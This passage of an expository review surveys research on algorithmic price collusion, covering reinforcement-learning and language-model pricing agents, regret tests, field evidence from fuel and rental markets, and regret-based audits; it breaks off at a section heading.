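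The programs played 100 runs of 50,000 rounds in the standard duopoly, choosing from a continuous range of prices. They learn faster than Q-learning because each observation also updates the estimates for nearby prices. If a round lasts an hour, 50,000 rounds take about six years, while the million rounds typical of Q-learning take 114 years.

Prices ended much lower than with Q-learning. The profit index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30. That average is below the 0.40 the paper gives for uniformly random pricing, so any case for collusion has to rest on how the programs respond to price cuts.

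The experimenter froze the networks, removed the randomness and forced one seller to play its best response for a round. This price cut lost money in 36% of cases. That is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because the figure had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level and the sellers had little extra profit to protect. It then fell to 29% before rising again.

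The paper also notes that most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a percent, but it averages the gain over 100 rounds. Gains that small would be expected even without any punishment. An index of 0.30 corresponds to a common price of about 1.56, where the best undercut raises profit by roughly 1% for one round, or 0.01% over 100 rounds, even if the rival never reacts.

The runs in which the cut lost money look more like collusion. The rival cut its price for one round, and the two sellers then raised their prices back in small steps, each matching the other. Choosing only these runs partly guarantees this pattern, since a best-response undercut can lose money only if later profits fall. Better evidence of punishment is that 83% of these cuts still lost money when the experimenter repeated them for five rounds. In one run that the paper examines closely, the sellers returned to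 their earlier prices after small deviations, but a large one sent both to a second resting point near the Nash price. So some pairs, though well under half, probably learned to punish price cuts.

The same paper briefly reports a test of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO updates its policy using the long-run profits from the prices it tried. It reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, but it did so by charging high prices unconditionally. Arslan and colleagues likewise found no learned punishment when they trained pricing agents by policy gradient.

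| Program | Rounds of training | Profit index | One-round cuts that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 400,000 to several million | 0.70 to 0.90 | More than 95% |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | About 0.30 | 36% |
| PPO | About 5,000 | Above 0.80 | High prices did not depend on punishment |

A program's learning speed and price level don't show whether it punishes rivals for undercutting it. PPO and Q-learning reach similar profits, but a rival could undercut the PPO seller without being punished.

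The effect of the entropy weight is less clear. Changing the settings of soft actor-critic by more than a factor of ten left some high prices and some punishment in place, and mainly changed the share of price cuts that lost money. Because the program tunes the temperature automatically, these changes do not isolate the temperature's effect. An experiment could separate the effect of noise from that of punishment by holding τ at several fixed values and recording both the price and the response to undercutting.

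### Two ways for traders to hold back

In a financial market, traders collude by trading less. Traders who know that an asset is worth more than its price want to buy a lot of it, but their orders push the price up and reveal what they know. If they all buy less, they earn more on each unit.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market of this kind. In each round, several informed traders learn the value v of a short-lived asset and submit orders. Noise traders add random orders, and a third group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's usual value v̄ and sells when it is above, without trying to infer any news from it. Their demand is −ξ(p − v̄). A market maker sees the total order flow y, which mixes informed and random orders, and sets the price p to keep both its inventory and its pricing error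 small. Solving its problem gives

p = v̄ + [ξy + θ(E[v | y] − v̄)] / (ξ² + θ)

where θ is the weight on pricing errors. If ξ is zero, the price equals the best estimate of the asset's value given the orders. If ξ is large, orders hardly move the price and informed traders can keep more of their advantage.

The informed traders use ε-greedy Q-learning, and the situation they respond to includes the previous round's price and asset value. They violate the guarantee's conditions in the same ways as Calvano and colleagues' sellers. Dou and colleagues found that the traders earn more than competitive profits in one of two ways, depending on the market.

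When ξ is large and there is little noise trading, the traders learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously while the price stays near its expected level. A large departure suggests that somebody has traded too much, and everyone responds with aggressive orders that reduce all their profits. This is tacit collusion in the usual sense. It requires low noise so that prices reveal overtrading. Orders must also move prices only a little, because otherwise there would be few profits to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders cannot sustain this collusion when noise is high or prices are very efficient.

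The programs nonetheless earn high profits in those markets, because of a bias in how they learn. The profit on an order is (v − p) times its size, so large orders have more variable profits. If a run of bad luck lowers a program's estimate of the value of an aggressive order, the program stops using that order and the estimate stays low. If a run of good luck raises the estimate, the program keeps using the order and the estimate comes back down. The programs therefore drop aggressive orders one after another, and all of them become too cautious at once.

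The size of the bias depends on how quickly the program discounts old profits. If each profit has independent noise with standard deviation σ, an estimate with learning rate α keeps a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)), however long the program runs. That is 0.23σ for α = 0.1 and 0.07σ for α = 0.01. Exp3 should not have this bias in the long run, because it corrects for options that it rarely tries.

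The two mechanisms leave different traces:

| | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise trading | Higher profits | Lower profits |
| More weight on the future | Higher profits | Little effect |
| Who loses most | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
| Punishment | Yes | No |

These predictions are more useful than a profit index because a researcher can vary noise or patience and see which way profits move. However, all the traders used identical programs, which Dou and colleagues say helps both mechanisms. In an extension, each trader could also choose how advanced its program was. The traders often settled on less advanced programs, although any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone.

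### Market makers who never see each other

A market maker quotes a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earns the spread between them. Den Boer and colleagues mention earlier studies, by Han and by Xiong and Cont, that reported collusive behaviour among learning market makers. But in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained several market makers with PPO and found "no evidence of collusion" when two profit-seeking ones competed.

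Market maker A trained first, without competitors. It was then frozen, so two more market makers, B1 and B2, each trained against an opponent that never adapted. B1 was trained to maximise its own profit, while B2 was rewarded only for A's losses. None of the three could observe a rival's quotes, so none could have learned to punish a price cut. These agents do not meet the guarantee's requirement to keep updating, and PPO does not score options by accumulated payoffs.

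| Pair | Average distance of quotes from the mid-price | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 2.49 and 2.13 | 37% and 63% |
| A and B2 | 2.52 and 1.48 | 16% and 84% |
| B1 and a copy of itself | 2.12 and 2.12 | 50% each |

Wang and colleagues infer that the agents act independently because their quotes and inventories differ. They also suggest that the agents could not collude because the mid-price moves at random, beyond their control. But market makers would collude on the spread, which they do control, and none of the study's measures compares the spread with a Nash benchmark.

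The simulation's rules give a rough Nash benchmark. A market maker that quotes at distance d from the mid-price receives orders in proportion to exp(−κd), which is logit demand without an outside option. If we ignore the penalty for holding inventory, the Nash distance is 2/κ. The market shares in the table imply κ is about 1.5, so the Nash distance is about 1.3. Every agent quoted farther from the mid-price than that, including the one that Wang and colleagues trained purely to hurt its rival.

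This is probably because training stopped early. The best response to A's distance of 2.49 is about 2.0, close to what B1 learned. The best response to B1 is about 1.8, and further rounds of undercutting would lead towards 1.3. When B1 met its own copy, both agents were frozen, so neither could undercut further. The title's "competition without collusion" is right about the mechanism. The spreads were still well above the competitive level, but freezing the agents is enough to explain that.

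### What happens when trained sellers meet strangers?

A firm would normally train its pricing software before using it, then face rivals whose software was trained separately. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by pairing sellers from different training runs, with exploration switched off but learning still on. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Most of what the sellers had learned was specific to their original partner, but their earlier training helped them adapt faster to a new one.

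Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose software that colludes. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers and sorted the resulting 1,000 strategies by how much they earned with their training partner and how well they resisted an opponent designed to exploit them. They called a strategy colluding if it did well with its partner but was easy to exploit, and robustly colluding if it did well with its partner and was hard to exploit. A third group colluded little. Each firm picked a group and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, then played against a seller it had never met for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

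Without further learning, two agents that had not trained together could earn less than competitive sellers. Freezing strategies therefore destroys high profits in a new pairing but preserves them between agents that trained together, whose index exceeded 0.80 with little or no adaptation.

High prices could return when the strategies were allowed to learn. Luo and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which neither firm would gain by switching to another option on the list. When both firms had a cost of 1, they both chose colluding strategies with the fast learning rate in one equilibrium, and the index reached about 0.70. In another, the firms mixed colluding and robustly colluding strategies, and the index reached about 0.50. Robust strategies do better by changing slowly, while easily exploited ones need to adapt quickly.

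These outcomes depended on favourable conditions. The index was lower when both firms had a cost of 0.8, because undercutting became more attractive. It also fell when the firms' initial value estimates reflected a belief that the rival was unlikely to cooperate. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion did not persist because the low-cost firm preferred a strategy that had learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their two sellers had trained together and neither could choose a different kind of strategy.

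The evidence on punishment is mixed. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between trained partners. A threat is credible if the seller would still want to carry out the punishment when the time came. Calvano and colleagues had also found that their sellers' strategies were rarely optimal after every possible history. Yet a strategy colludes robustly only if even a clever opponent does best by cooperating with it, and a strategy that didn't respond to price cuts could hardly meet that condition. A seller with such a strategy seems to have learned to punish price cuts whether or not doing so is in its interest at that moment.

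The main limitation is that firms could choose only from a list of programs. In the Q-learning experiments, the list contained only Q-learning programs, so an equilibrium there means that no other program on the list does better. In a separate experiment, sellers that had learned by an upper confidence bound rule, with separate records for each pair of previous prices, sustained higher prices with one another than the Q-learning sellers did. But when Luo and colleagues added a Q-learning program with random starting values, it did well enough against these sellers to enter the equilibrium, even though most trained Q-learning sellers could exploit that program. Neither list included Exp3 or multiplicative weights, so the experiments do not show whether a firm facing these sellers would prefer a no-regret softmax rule.

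## Do language-model agents behave like no-regret softmax learners?

Instead of training a pricing program in its own market, a firm can give a language model its sales history and ask for the next price. The model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, drawing each token from a softmax of scores that its network calculates from the text so far. Such a seller therefore chooses by a softmax rule, as multiplicative weights does.

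But we can infer almost nothing about regret from the shared formula, because any list of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms. Multiplicative weights uses accumulated payoffs as scores, whereas a language model's scores come from a network trained mainly to continue text. The user sets the sampling temperature, usually to a constant, and it also affects every word of reasoning the model writes before the price. At a temperature of zero the model is deterministic, and no deterministic rule can be no-regret.

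A language model could still be a no-regret learner if its network turned the history in the prompt into scores that track accumulated profits. To find out whether it does this, we have to look at its choices.

### Regret in short tests

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3, which all date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. In each round the model wrote a probability for each option, so the randomness did not have to come from the token softmax. It then saw the loss that every option would have produced (full feedback), and the next prompt contained the whole record. The prompt did not ask for low regret. The basic tests had two options and lasted 25 rounds.

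No finite experiment can show that regret per round goes to zero, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. The first counts how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If falls were no more likely than rises, the chance of seeing 17 or more falls in 24 steps would be about 3%. The second fits total regret to a power of the number of rounds, t, and counts an exponent below 1 as sublinear growth.

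Both tests are easy to pass. Suppose a learner's total regret after t rounds is 1 + 0.1t. Its average regret per round never falls below 0.1, so it is not no-regret. Yet over 25 rounds, its average regret falls at all 24 steps, and the fitted exponent is about 0.40. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the first test is weaker than the property they want to establish.

By these tests, regret was sublinear in most settings, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than FTRL. Results were worse in longer runs. Over 500 rounds of random losses, with GPT-4o seeing only running totals, its regret grew with an exponent of about 0.85, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for FTRL and 0.5 for √T growth.

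The models also played repeated games against each other, including a prisoner's dilemma, and again mostly had sublinear regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each, and two who defect earn 2 each. A player earns exactly 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, so regret per round equals the average probability of cooperating. Low regret in this game therefore means that the models did not learn to collude.

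A no-regret learner needs low regret against every sequence of payoffs, though, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two simple ones. In the first, the better option alternates, with some noise in the losses. In the second, the option to which the model gives the higher probability has a loss of 10 and the other has none, so a learner can keep its regret low only by keeping the probabilities close to fifty-fifty. Over 20 repetitions, neither test could reject linear growth in regret. GPT-4 did well when the alternation had no noise, because it recognised the alternating pattern, which defeats Follow the Leader.

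Another result is more direct evidence against a hidden softmax over totals. Such a rule would make the same choices whether it was given the full history or only the totals. On a sequence that alternates for a while and then stops, GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw the full history, but far more regret than FTRL when it saw only the totals. It was evidently using patterns in the history that the totals leave out.

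With bandit feedback, the experimenters helped the models by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that option, as EXP3 does. Without this correction, GPT-4o stopped choosing the best of the five options for the entire second half of the run in 20% of runs.

### Could training on text produce a no-regret learner?

Park and colleagues prove that it could, under strong assumptions. They assume that a person has a hidden cost zᵢ for each option i, and that the training text contains t noisy observations of these costs, followed by the option that is truly best for that person. A model that learns to predict this text perfectly will give each option the correct probability of being best, given the observations.

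Now let the hidden costs and the noise follow normal distributions, with the costs centred on zero. Write Sᵢ for the sum of the observations of option i, σ for the standard deviation of the noise, and k for the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the costs. Given the observations, zᵢ has mean Sᵢ/(t + k) and standard deviation σ/√(t + k). Multiplying all the costs by t + k does not change which one is lowest, so the model names option i exactly as often as option i has the lowest value of

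Sᵢ + σ√(t + k) · εᵢ

where the εᵢ are independent standard normal shocks. This is Follow the Perturbed Leader, with normal shocks instead of the extreme-value shocks that give softmax, and the noise grows with √t, a rate that suits the guarantee. Economists call such noisy choice quantal response, the behaviour behind quantal response equilibrium.

If each option is a single token, the result holds at a sampling temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the same model would always choose the option with the lowest total loss, which is the Follow the Leader rule. The user's temperature setting could therefore remove a guarantee that training had produced.

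It is doubtful how far the theorem applies to real models, because developers have not published details of their training data, and Park and colleagues concede that the assumptions may not hold. When they fitted the noisy-choice rule to GPT-4's answers, it predicted them well where GPT-4 had low regret and poorly where GPT-4 failed.

A developer could also train a model directly for low regret. The paper's "regret-loss" calculates the model's regret on many sampled sequences of losses and gives the most weight to the worst results. It doesn't require anyone to label the right answers. For a network with a single layer of attention, the component language models are built on, the paper proves that this loss is lowest when the network implements FTRL with a squared penalty instead of entropy. Small networks trained this way had low regret on both of the sequences where GPT-4 had failed to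 achieve it.

### High prices from an ordinary prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the standard logit duopoly for 300 rounds. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when alone in the market. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, plus notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was not told the demand curve or that its rival was a program. The prompt instructed each agent to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The sampling temperature was 1 throughout.

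The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the Nash level. With the first prompt, profits were close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. When agents with different prompts competed, the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

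In February 2026, Fish and colleagues retested the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit gives an index of only 0.43, less than half the 0.89 that two sellers would get if both charged 1.79. Some pairs must have set prices too high or too far apart to gain much.

The agents may have kept prices high because they feared punishment, but their plans mentioned price wars in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. This raised the agent's price by an average of 0.039 compared with the original run, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The written text therefore influences prices, but one agent's worry about a price war does not show that its rival would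 start one.

To assess how agents respond to a rival's price, Fish and colleagues rely on a regression of each price on both sellers' previous prices. A rival's price that was 0.10 lower was associated with a price 0.010 lower in the next round under the first prompt, and 0.002 lower under the second. A seller that merely best-responds would cut its price by about 0.03 to 0.04. Even if the rival's cut lasted, the coefficients for the first prompt imply a total response of only 0.02. Tran and Yu also obtained a positive coefficient from an agent told to consider only current profit, and such an agent has no reason to punish its rival. The regression is therefore weak evidence of punishment, although it could understate the response to a large cut because prices barely move once a market has settled.

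### Changing the prompt or the rival

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in the same market. They ran each condition ten times with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Both prompts set δ = 0.95 | 1.80 |
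| Both prompts set δ = 0 | 1.47 |
| One prompt sets δ = 0.95, the other δ = 0 | 1.62 |
| One seller cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 |
| One seller is a smaller model with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 |
| One seller is a Q-learning program that continues to learn | 1.58 |
| One seller is a frozen Q-learning program | 1.51 |

For the Q-learning rivals, the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last round, because those pairs never settled. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in patience, data or algorithm. The table does show that high prices are fragile, but the researchers never forced a seller to undercut, so we don't know whether sellers punished undercutting in the first place.

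They explain the effect of hidden prices by arguing that a seller cannot punish a price cut it cannot see. In the logit market, though, a seller with δ = 0.95 would not undercut the monopoly price if its rival detected even 4% of cuts and then charged the Nash price forever. A seller without price data could also have inferred a cut from a fall in its own sales. Hiding prices may instead have mattered because the seller had no rival's price in its prompt to match, although the Qwen models of Arslan and colleagues still charged more with a fixed partner when prices were hidden.

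The paper also reports that collusion breaks up as the number of sellers grows. It compares every market with the duopoly Nash price of 1.47, but the Nash price falls as more sellers enter. Recalculating the benchmarks from the logit formula gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Average price | Above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
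| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

With three sellers, prices reached the monopoly level exactly. With four, prices were as far above the Nash level for that market size as they were with two. With five, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, but the lowest final price was still 15% above the Nash level, not 3% as the paper reports.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Keppo and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that their profit index was only about 0.14. Two sellers with δ = 0 charged 1.05, barely above cost, and earned 0.023 per round each, although either could have earned 0.079 by charging about 1.33. Telling the patient pair to avoid collusion lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04. These sellers responded strongly to the wording of the prompt and much less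 to their profits, whereas a softmax over accumulated profits would do the opposite.

Wording can also fail to have the expected effect. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profits are better than later ones. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

### Training on profits

Tran and Yu trained small language models on the profits themselves, mostly a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Their method, GRPO, compares eight sessions at a time and makes a price more likely if the profits that followed it were above the group's average. The rival during training was either a copy of the model, a tit-for-tat program that repeated the model's last price, or a cheater that kept undercutting the monopoly price. The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one seller to cut its price by 10%. In the first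 training run of each kind, the results were:

| Rival in training | Profit index of two copies | Rival's cut divided by the forced cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Against tit-for-tat, the model learned to keep its price high, which was the right choice under policy regret but not under external regret. When trained with each price credited only with the current round's profit, the same model undercut until it reached the Nash price. When two copies of the model trained against tit-for-tat played each other, both charged high prices, but neither punished price cuts, and a 10% price cut was profitable.

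The model that faced the cheater learned to match price cuts, and two copies of it matched each other's cuts. In four of nine training runs, this matching made a 10% cut unprofitable at high prices. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, so the pair was not in equilibrium.

A price war would have deterred the cheater and earned more than matching, but the model never learned to start one. It tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a price cut. The token softmax gives every price some chance, but the chance of a war was too small for the model to learn from, and GRPO, unlike EXP3, does not correct for rarely tried prices during play. When the researchers forced a war into one answer in ten, the model learned to start one, though in most runs only in the situations where they had forced it.

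Among nine prompted pricing agents without this training, Tran and Yu found that only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a rival's 10% cut in full, whereas a best responder would have matched 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level. Most of the other agents seemed to follow rules of thumb. Multiplying all money amounts by ten, which changes nothing about the market, shifted the price index in six of seven tests with open models.

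### Do the regret tests and the pricing experiments conflict?

GPT-4 had low regret in most of the tests by Park and colleagues and charged high prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. These results are compatible, partly because both sets of experiments were short. If two sellers both keep their price at 1.80, each has an external regret of about 0.037 per round. After 300 rounds, the regret bound for a well-tuned softmax rule with 15 prices and full feedback is still higher, at 0.058 per round. If the seller sees only the profit from its own price, the bound takes about 11,000 rounds to fall below 0.037. So a 300-round pricing experiment cannot show that a language model has more regret than the guarantee allows. A 25-round test is also too short to show that the model would meet the guarantee in the long run.

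The prompts also differed. In the regret tests, they showed the model what each option would have earned against its opponents' current behaviour, which makes the better reply easy to see. The pricing prompts gave agents a history of prices and instructions to maximise long-run profit against a rival that might react. A model could defect in the first setting but not in the second, even if it works the same way in both.

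In the standard logit duopoly, sellers with low external regret cannot keep prices high indefinitely, because the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. If language-model sellers kept their prices near 1.80 indefinitely, they would not be no-regret learners in that market, even if they did well in other tests. Researchers could check this by giving one model the same market in two forms, once with the price history and once with a list of what every price would have earned. In both, they would measure the model's regret and force a price cut.

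## What is known about algorithms in real markets, and can their regret be measured?

Field studies try to infer from prices how firms set them, because researchers cannot experiment on the software that a petrol company or a landlord uses, and often cannot find out which software it is. In the lab, they can give a language model the same market twice, freeze a trained program or force it to cut its price.

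### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database almost immediately. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team measured how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

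Well-managed stations may adopt software sooner and earn more for other reasons. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often subsidise new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

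Better demand forecasts alone would not easily explain this, because they should also help a station without competitors. The main result also held under a different method of identifying adopters. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures instead of four and counted 30% of stations as adopters. Margins still rose by 38% in duopolies where both stations adopted, and did not change where only one adopted.

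The weakest step is inferring which stations adopted the software. A manager who faces a newly automated rival may start changing prices more often and reacting faster, and the station would then wrongly count as an adopter. Predicting adoption from a station's brand does not fix this if the brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for reasons unrelated to software.

The evidence for tacit collusion is weaker than the evidence for higher margins. Once all stations in a market had adopted, they were more likely to answer a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations adopted. Assad and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign that the software was learning not to compete. The delay fits the slow learning in simulations, but station owners could also have changed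 their settings during that year. These results show how often stations responded to rivals, but not whether they cut their prices further than self-interest required.

We don't know whether the software learned at all. The Danish company a2i Systems, which has published more detail than any other vendor, describes a neural network that predicts outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and other data. The program then sets prices to meet the owner's goals. Its description mentions neither Q-learning nor deliberate experiments. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany, although a German trade magazine had reported its software on sale there. The data also don't show whether rivals bought from the same vendor, which is why Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software.

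### Sellers that follow rules

A Swedish government inquiry into fuel prices collected data that the German study lacked, on which algorithm each station used and when. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) analyzes these data for 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. Rule-based pricing was pervasive, and three of the four major chains bought their rules from outside vendors. Stations that adopted AI changed their prices much more often afterward. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak.

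With so few AI stations, the lower margins are weak evidence about AI pricing in general. The Swedish results are more useful for interpreting the German ones. In Swedish duopolies, algorithms also responded to price cuts faster than people did, and most of them followed fixed rules. A fast response to price cuts is therefore poor evidence that a program has learned to punish them.

Many sellers on online marketplaces also use pricing rules. Leon Musolff studied Amazon sellers who used automatic repricing software. A typical rule slightly undercuts the cheapest rival, and some rules also return to a high price at regular intervals, which gives rivals a chance to follow. Prices can then rise and fall in cycles even though no program is learning from its profits. Any learning in such a market is done by the seller who chooses the rule. These rules are neither softmax nor FTRL, and they have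 no regret guarantee.

### Rents set through one vendor

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that nearly one in four rental homes in multifamily buildings were priced using a RealPage algorithm. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents.

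Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, hand-collected the dates when management companies adopted pricing software and combined them with rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Adopters responded more to the market, charging less in downturns and more in recoveries, but that could simply be good pricing. To test for coordination, they estimated how tenants choose between buildings and compared how well competition and joint profit maximisation fitted the observed rents. Landlords who maximise joint profit charge more than competing ones, for the same reason as a monopolist with two products.

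The test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, but not between users of different software. Calder-Wang and Kim put the resulting increase at $25 per home per month across 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year. Their presentation slides from the same month give $53, which would be about $2.7 billion a year, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. They also caution in the slides that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion".

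The conclusion depends on the model of the rental market. An apartment building that is almost full cannot take in many tenants from a rival, which limits what landlords can gain by coordinating. A landlord may keep a flat empty for a month because it expects a higher rent later, and in a model that ignores this, waiting could look like coordination. Shared data can also change rents even when every landlord sets the rent that is best for itself. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a model to separate the effect of information from that of collusion.

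Even a firm finding of coordination would not bear directly on learning theory, because a single vendor that sees many landlords' data could recommend high rents to all of them without any program learning through repeated play that undercutting does not pay. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the RealPage case noted that landlords had adopted the software at different times, had only partly delegated pricing to it and had no mechanism to enforce the alleged conspiracy. For these and other reasons, the court applied the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's actual effects, rather than the per se rule, under which price-fixing is illegal whatever its effects. Partial delegation makes the algorithm harder to study, because some of the final rents reflect human decisions.

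### Could these data reveal a softmax rule?

A complete log of a program's choices would make the question easy to answer. If a seller applies a softmax to accumulated profits, the probabilities xᵢ and xⱼ of any two prices satisfy

log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)/τ

An investigator could plot the left side against the difference in accumulated profits and check for a straight line, after adjusting for any known changes in temperature. Under FTRL with a squared penalty, the difference in the probabilities themselves would be linear in the profit difference, as long as both prices have positive probability. A fixed undercutting rule would produce neither linear relationship.

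Field data contain almost none of the quantities in this formula. They show the price charged at each moment but not the probabilities from which a program may have drawn it. The German database doesn't record how much petrol each station sold, so researchers cannot calculate from it alone what another price would have earned. Costs, weather and demand also change, and a price that looks random may be a fixed response to something the economist cannot see.

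How quickly a station responds to a rival's price cut is weak evidence of which pricing rule it uses. A well-tuned softmax over accumulated profits hardly reacts to a single undercut, so a station that answers every cut within minutes is probably not using the simplest form of that rule. But it could be using a version that keeps a separate record of profits for each price its rival might charge. Its choice would then change as soon as the rival's price did, even though each record changed slowly.

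### Measuring regret directly

A regulator may not need to know the pricing formula if it can measure how well the resulting prices performed. Economists already do something similar for bidders in online advertising auctions. Hartline describes a method that uses the record of bids to calculate how much more or less a bidder would have won and paid with each alternative bid. Each alternative rules out some combinations of the bidder's private value and its regret. The analyst then picks the value that implies the smallest regret. This works because the auction's rules determine what would have happened after any other bid.

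Hartline and colleagues designed their 2024 audit for sellers that cannot see what they would have sold at another price. In each round, the seller logs the probability of every price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The auditor doesn't need the pricing program's code or the rivals' prices. To estimate demand at each price, the auditor uses the correction from EXP3, dividing each round's quantity sold by the probability of the price charged and entering 0 for every other price. The auditor then averages the entries for each price, multiplies the average by the profit margin at that price, and calculates swap regret, also known as calibrated regret.

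Take the logit market with a cost of 1 and three allowed prices. The rival always charges 1.925. The seller does so with probability 0.8 and charges 1.66 and 1.473 with probability 0.1 each. Suppose that ten logged rounds happen to match these probabilities exactly:

| Price | Probability | Times charged | Share sold each time | Sum of entries | Estimated demand | Profit at that demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
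| 1.925 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.365 | 3.65 | 0.365 | 0.338 |
| 1.66 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.624 | 6.24 | 0.624 | 0.412 |
| 1.473 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.778 | 7.78 | 0.778 | 0.368 |

The best replacement for both 1.473 and 1.925 is 1.66. Replacing 1.925 gains 0.8 × 0.074 and replacing 1.473 gains 0.1 × 0.044, so calibrated regret is 0.064 per round. By comparison, if the rival charges 1.473, a seller that charges 1.473 with probability 0.8 and each of the other two prices with probability 0.1 has a regret of 0.013, all of it from experimenting with those two prices.

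### How many rounds does an audit need?

The regulator chooses a tolerated regret, r. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r. The margin keeps a seller from passing merely because its log contains too little information. Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − α, passing sellers with regret below r and failing those above 2r, if the number of rounds is at least

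2 log(2k²/α) · (k·pₘₐₓ/r)² · (1/x + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, pₘₐₓ is the highest price and x is the smallest probability that the seller gives to any price.

With r = 0.02 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 119 million rounds for the three-price example, or about 226 years at one price a minute. This requirement is very conservative. If the log comes from steady behaviour, as in the example, an ordinary standard-error calculation gives a margin of 0.02 after about 15,000 rounds, or roughly 100 days at one price every ten minutes. A practical audit would need a formula that gives a number much closer to 15,000, and finding one is among the problems that Hartline and colleagues leave open.

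More experiments make the audit faster but cost the seller money. In the competitive comparison above, charging each of the two unsuitable prices 10% of the time costs about 6% of profit. Lowering each probability to 1% cuts the cost to about 0.6% but multiplies the theorem's number of rounds by 84. Any good algorithm can take part in the 2024 audit by charging random prices with a small probability, provided that it still works well when it skips those rounds.

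### When the regulator does not know the cost

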